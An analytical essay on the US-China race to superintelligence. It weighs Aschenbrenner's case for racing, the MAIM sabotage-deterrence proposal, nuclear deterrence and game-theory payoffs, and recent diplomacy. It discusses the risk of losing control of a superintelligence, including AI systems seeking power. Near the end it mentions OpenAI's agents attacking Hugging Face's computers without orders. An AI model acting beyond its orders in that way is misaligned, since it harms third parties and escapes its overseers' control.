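Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while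 Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

He didn't think the American lead was safe. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster, and it could steal the algorithms. He also wanted a lead of about two years, so that the United States could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems and still be ahead.

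Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty with China "fanciful", partly because he thinks both sides would have strong reasons to cheat. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few more. If both had cut their arsenals to almost nothing, a country that cheated could quickly have gained an overwhelming advantage. He expects an AI treaty to resemble the second case. If a lead of a few months is decisive, each side will be tempted to start a secret crash programme and will fear that the other already has.

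He would rather offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the idea had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy. They thought most people in Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

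Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is closer to that more general aim. The company argues that AI will soon enable authoritarian governments to repress people on an unprecedented scale, and perhaps to alter the balance of power among nations. It thinks the United States and its allies have limited time to prevent this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, their most important asset is their lead in computing power, which export controls on advanced chips help to protect. A government could follow this advice by refusing to sell chips, without telling its own laboratories to work faster.

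ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding these beliefs like religious doctrine and ignoring evidence against them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with Chinese developers. It could still be right about what an authoritarian government could do with AI.

### Why a rival might not wait

Aschenbrenner recognises the main danger in his own plan. He writes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because there will be only a short time to disable a rival's computers before the rival develops something like an impenetrable missile defence. He hopes his deal would prevent such an attack, but it faces the commitment problem that Fearon described. He would offer the deal when the United States was about to win, so China would have to trust a country that could soon break its promises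 without punishment.

Suppose a country values its independence at 100, living under the leader's control at 20 and a large war at 0. It thinks the leader has an 80% chance of gaining control over it. Waiting is then worth 36, so an attack that either stops the leader or starts a large war is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 36%. If the country believed the leader's promises and so valued living under its control at 60, the chance of success would have to be above 68%. A deal could therefore do a lot to prevent war if the weaker side believed it.

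Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

1. China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing to build it, and the United States has no race to win.
2. The United States hides its progress. This would be hard, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
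3. China thinks it is likely enough to win that it need not attack. But then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Better security against spies doesn't remove the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't steal American research. If it can, the American lead will be short. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI, in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows that the players found such an attack plausible, but it is weak evidence of how likely a real one would be.

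Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. In the 1940s the United States did not attack even a rival that had no atomic bomb. Yet it later risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody planned to attack a data centre.

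### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that if every major power is ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, no power can expect its own attempt to succeed, so none has much reason to try.

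A state would have several ways to respond to a threatening project. In order of severity, they are:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which disrupts the project without revealing who did it.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, as a last resort.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Hendrycks and his co-authors think such measures would cost a state less than a huge investment in racing and would be less likely to fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors are particularly worried that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in this warning, which Rendall and colleagues quote.

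Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish a country after it attacks. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to stop a project before it is finished, because by assumption nobody could punish the winner afterwards. The potential saboteur therefore has to know how far its rival has got and be able to damage whatever the project depends on, and both sides have to know roughly what would provoke an attack.

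Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. Even in the United States, outsiders didn't learn about Anthropic's Model 2 until months after the company had finished training it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly concludes that its rival is training the rival's most advanced system there. The state might conclude this because the rival has started to hide its work. Spies could reduce the uncertainty, but a government that knows it is being spied on has more reason to hide its work.

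It is also unclear what should count as crossing the line. AI has taken over research gradually, with no single event like a nuclear test to mark the change. Participants in a panel held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions based on current benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work independently for long periods, or significantly affect military outcomes. These are better questions, but the answers are still matters of degree. A state might bomb an ordinary commercial project if it acted early, or be too late if it waited for certainty.

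One answer is that the line does not have to be exact, since a government that is unsure where it lies may keep well away from it. This works only if the government knows there is a line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that all the important decision-makers would already have to believe in MAIM for it to work, and they cite a warning from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. In AI, that person might be the head of a company, who has customers to satisfy and may know little about what a foreign government considers a provocation.

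The last requirement, that the saboteur can reach its target, may become harder to meet. States with strong cyber forces have rarely carried out very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime. A leading project could also use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. Hendrycks and his co-authors intend physical attacks as a last resort, but they cannot ensure that the milder options will keep working.

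Even successful attacks would probably only delay a rival's progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make good targets. They also worry that states would build AI systems to watch and undermine their rivals, which might encourage those systems to seek power. But states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is hard to say how much MAIM would add to this danger.

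The best defence of MAIM is that its critics should compare it with a race, not with a peaceful world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot tell which would increase it more. A delay would at least give researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to negotiate. MAIM is also partly a prediction that states would sabotage a rival that was about to win. If that is right, they will have the incentive to do so whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and it would be safer for them to discuss the limits in advance.

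### Whether superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive military advantage without a way to avoid retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide several. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

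Fearon is sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He makes this argument in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Sceptics also point out that a brilliant idea for a weapon still has to go through procurement and production.

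Nuclear deterrence also requires only a few weapons to survive an attack. Aschenbrenner's example of good missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, "99%" of which the defenders intercepted. At that rate, about three out of 300 nuclear missiles would get through. Suppose instead that a surprise attack destroyed 95% of the 300 missiles on the ground, and the defence then stopped each of the remaining 15 with 99% reliability. The attacker would still have a 14% chance of being hit by at least one. Its leaders would have to accept that risk while relying on weapons that nobody had used together in a war. The Gulf War is a poor guide to this decision because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

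This calculation assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. An attack on the command system could stop all of them at once by preventing anyone from ordering a launch. There may also be methods that nobody has thought of. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh compare a superintelligence's powers to those traditionally ascribed to gods, and Rendall and colleagues say that speculating about what it could do might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would succeed. If the winner led by only a few months, it would have had little time to build anything, so Fearon's doubts seem better founded than Aschenbrenner's confidence.

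Even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear weapons might be quicker to use them in a crisis. Scepticism about step 3 therefore reduces the risk of war only if governments share it.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a country would have to survive three dangers to win, the first of which is an attack by a rival.

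The second is losing control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, which would leave little time to develop new ways to control the system. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too.

The third danger arises even if people keep control of the system. The few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy by winning the race, even if it entered to protect democracy.

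Racing can be rational despite these dangers. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead, much as players do in Tan's "suicide region". But Katzke and Futerman argue that two countries that understood the dangers would both prefer that neither built superintelligence. Each would race only if it expected the other to, which makes this a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

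Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change them as their argument proceeds. The last column shows how confident a country would have to be that its rival will hold back before it would do better by holding back too.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races | Confidence needed |
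| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Equal only at 100% |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs, so the 33% is just an illustration. But the table shows that even after the first three stages of the argument, a country with any doubt about its rival would still do better by racing. Holding back becomes reasonable only at the last stage, so the case against racing depends heavily on whether cooperation would be worth as much as that stage assumes.

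They may have been too cautious at the third stage. If the winner is unlikely to dominate, losing should also be less bad, yet they leave the loser's payoff at 0. If that payoff rose to 1, a country would gain nothing by racing, even against a rival that was certain to race.

Katzke and Futerman's example is more favourable to restraint. Each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country does better by holding back if there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so restraint could make sense even if inspections were far from perfect. Aschenbrenner would presumably dispute the lone racer's payoff of 2. If a country could expect more than 10 from racing alone, the prisoner's dilemma would return and a treaty would be as unstable as he fears. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether racing alone would probably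 lead to a safe victory, or to a war, a coup or a system the country could not control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two good reasons to place a lower value on racing. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And many safety tests are useful only if a developer can stop when a system fails one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner would gain, since rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its work. AI companies reach about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 protects against the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state.

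They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think no real country is in that position, because holding back makes a rival less likely to race. In their paper with Rendall, they add that a country can make a race safer without a treaty by sharing research on how to control AI. A country has reason to share this research because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

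A treaty would be harder to verify than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They argue that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI and watch it without learning many military secrets. That seems less plausible now than it did in 2024, because the companies automating AI research also sell AI to the public. Inspectors would need to know what a company was doing with its computers, which is the information the company and its government most want to protect. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would also become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with far less computing power.

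### Whether China is racing to AGI

The case for racing usually assumes that China is racing too, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to build AGI first. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to be first to AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game" from American ones, though they too are rushing to build world-class models.

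American Affairs describes several schools of thought about AI in China. Supporters of "embodied AI" tend to think that larger language models will not lead to AGI, and they expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. Recent national documents, including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, mention embodied AI. But the most influential view may be that AI is something like electricity, which is also how Ding and Dafoe see it.

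CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more cautious. It describes China's approach as a messy, still-developing mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but does not guide the AI community as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so. This seems the safest conclusion, because public statements can't rule out a secret programme, and a country that builds chips, data centres and good models for ordinary economic reasons will have much of what it would need to race later.

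Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating a threat that helps their business. Fear of AGI cannot fully explain US restrictions on China, though. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and key officials became more concerned about AGI only afterwards.

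American policy has not been consistent either. The Trump administration's AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Yet the government has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months could determine who rules the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. In an October 2026 paper with Rendall, they still find much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, but warn that China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

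### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. The next exchange was due by November.

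CNAS recommends such talks and wants AGI on the agenda. It also recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These recommendations are compatible, since a government can negotiate with a rival while preparing for the talks to fail. They also show that the country leading the race may consider sabotage as readily as the one behind.

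A channel for governments to discuss incidents would be most useful if one country's AI agent attacked another's computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attacked government would have to decide whether the attack was an accident or the start of a sabotage campaign, and the other government could use the channel to explain what happened. The channel would not limit what either country builds, and a government that expected to lose everything would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.
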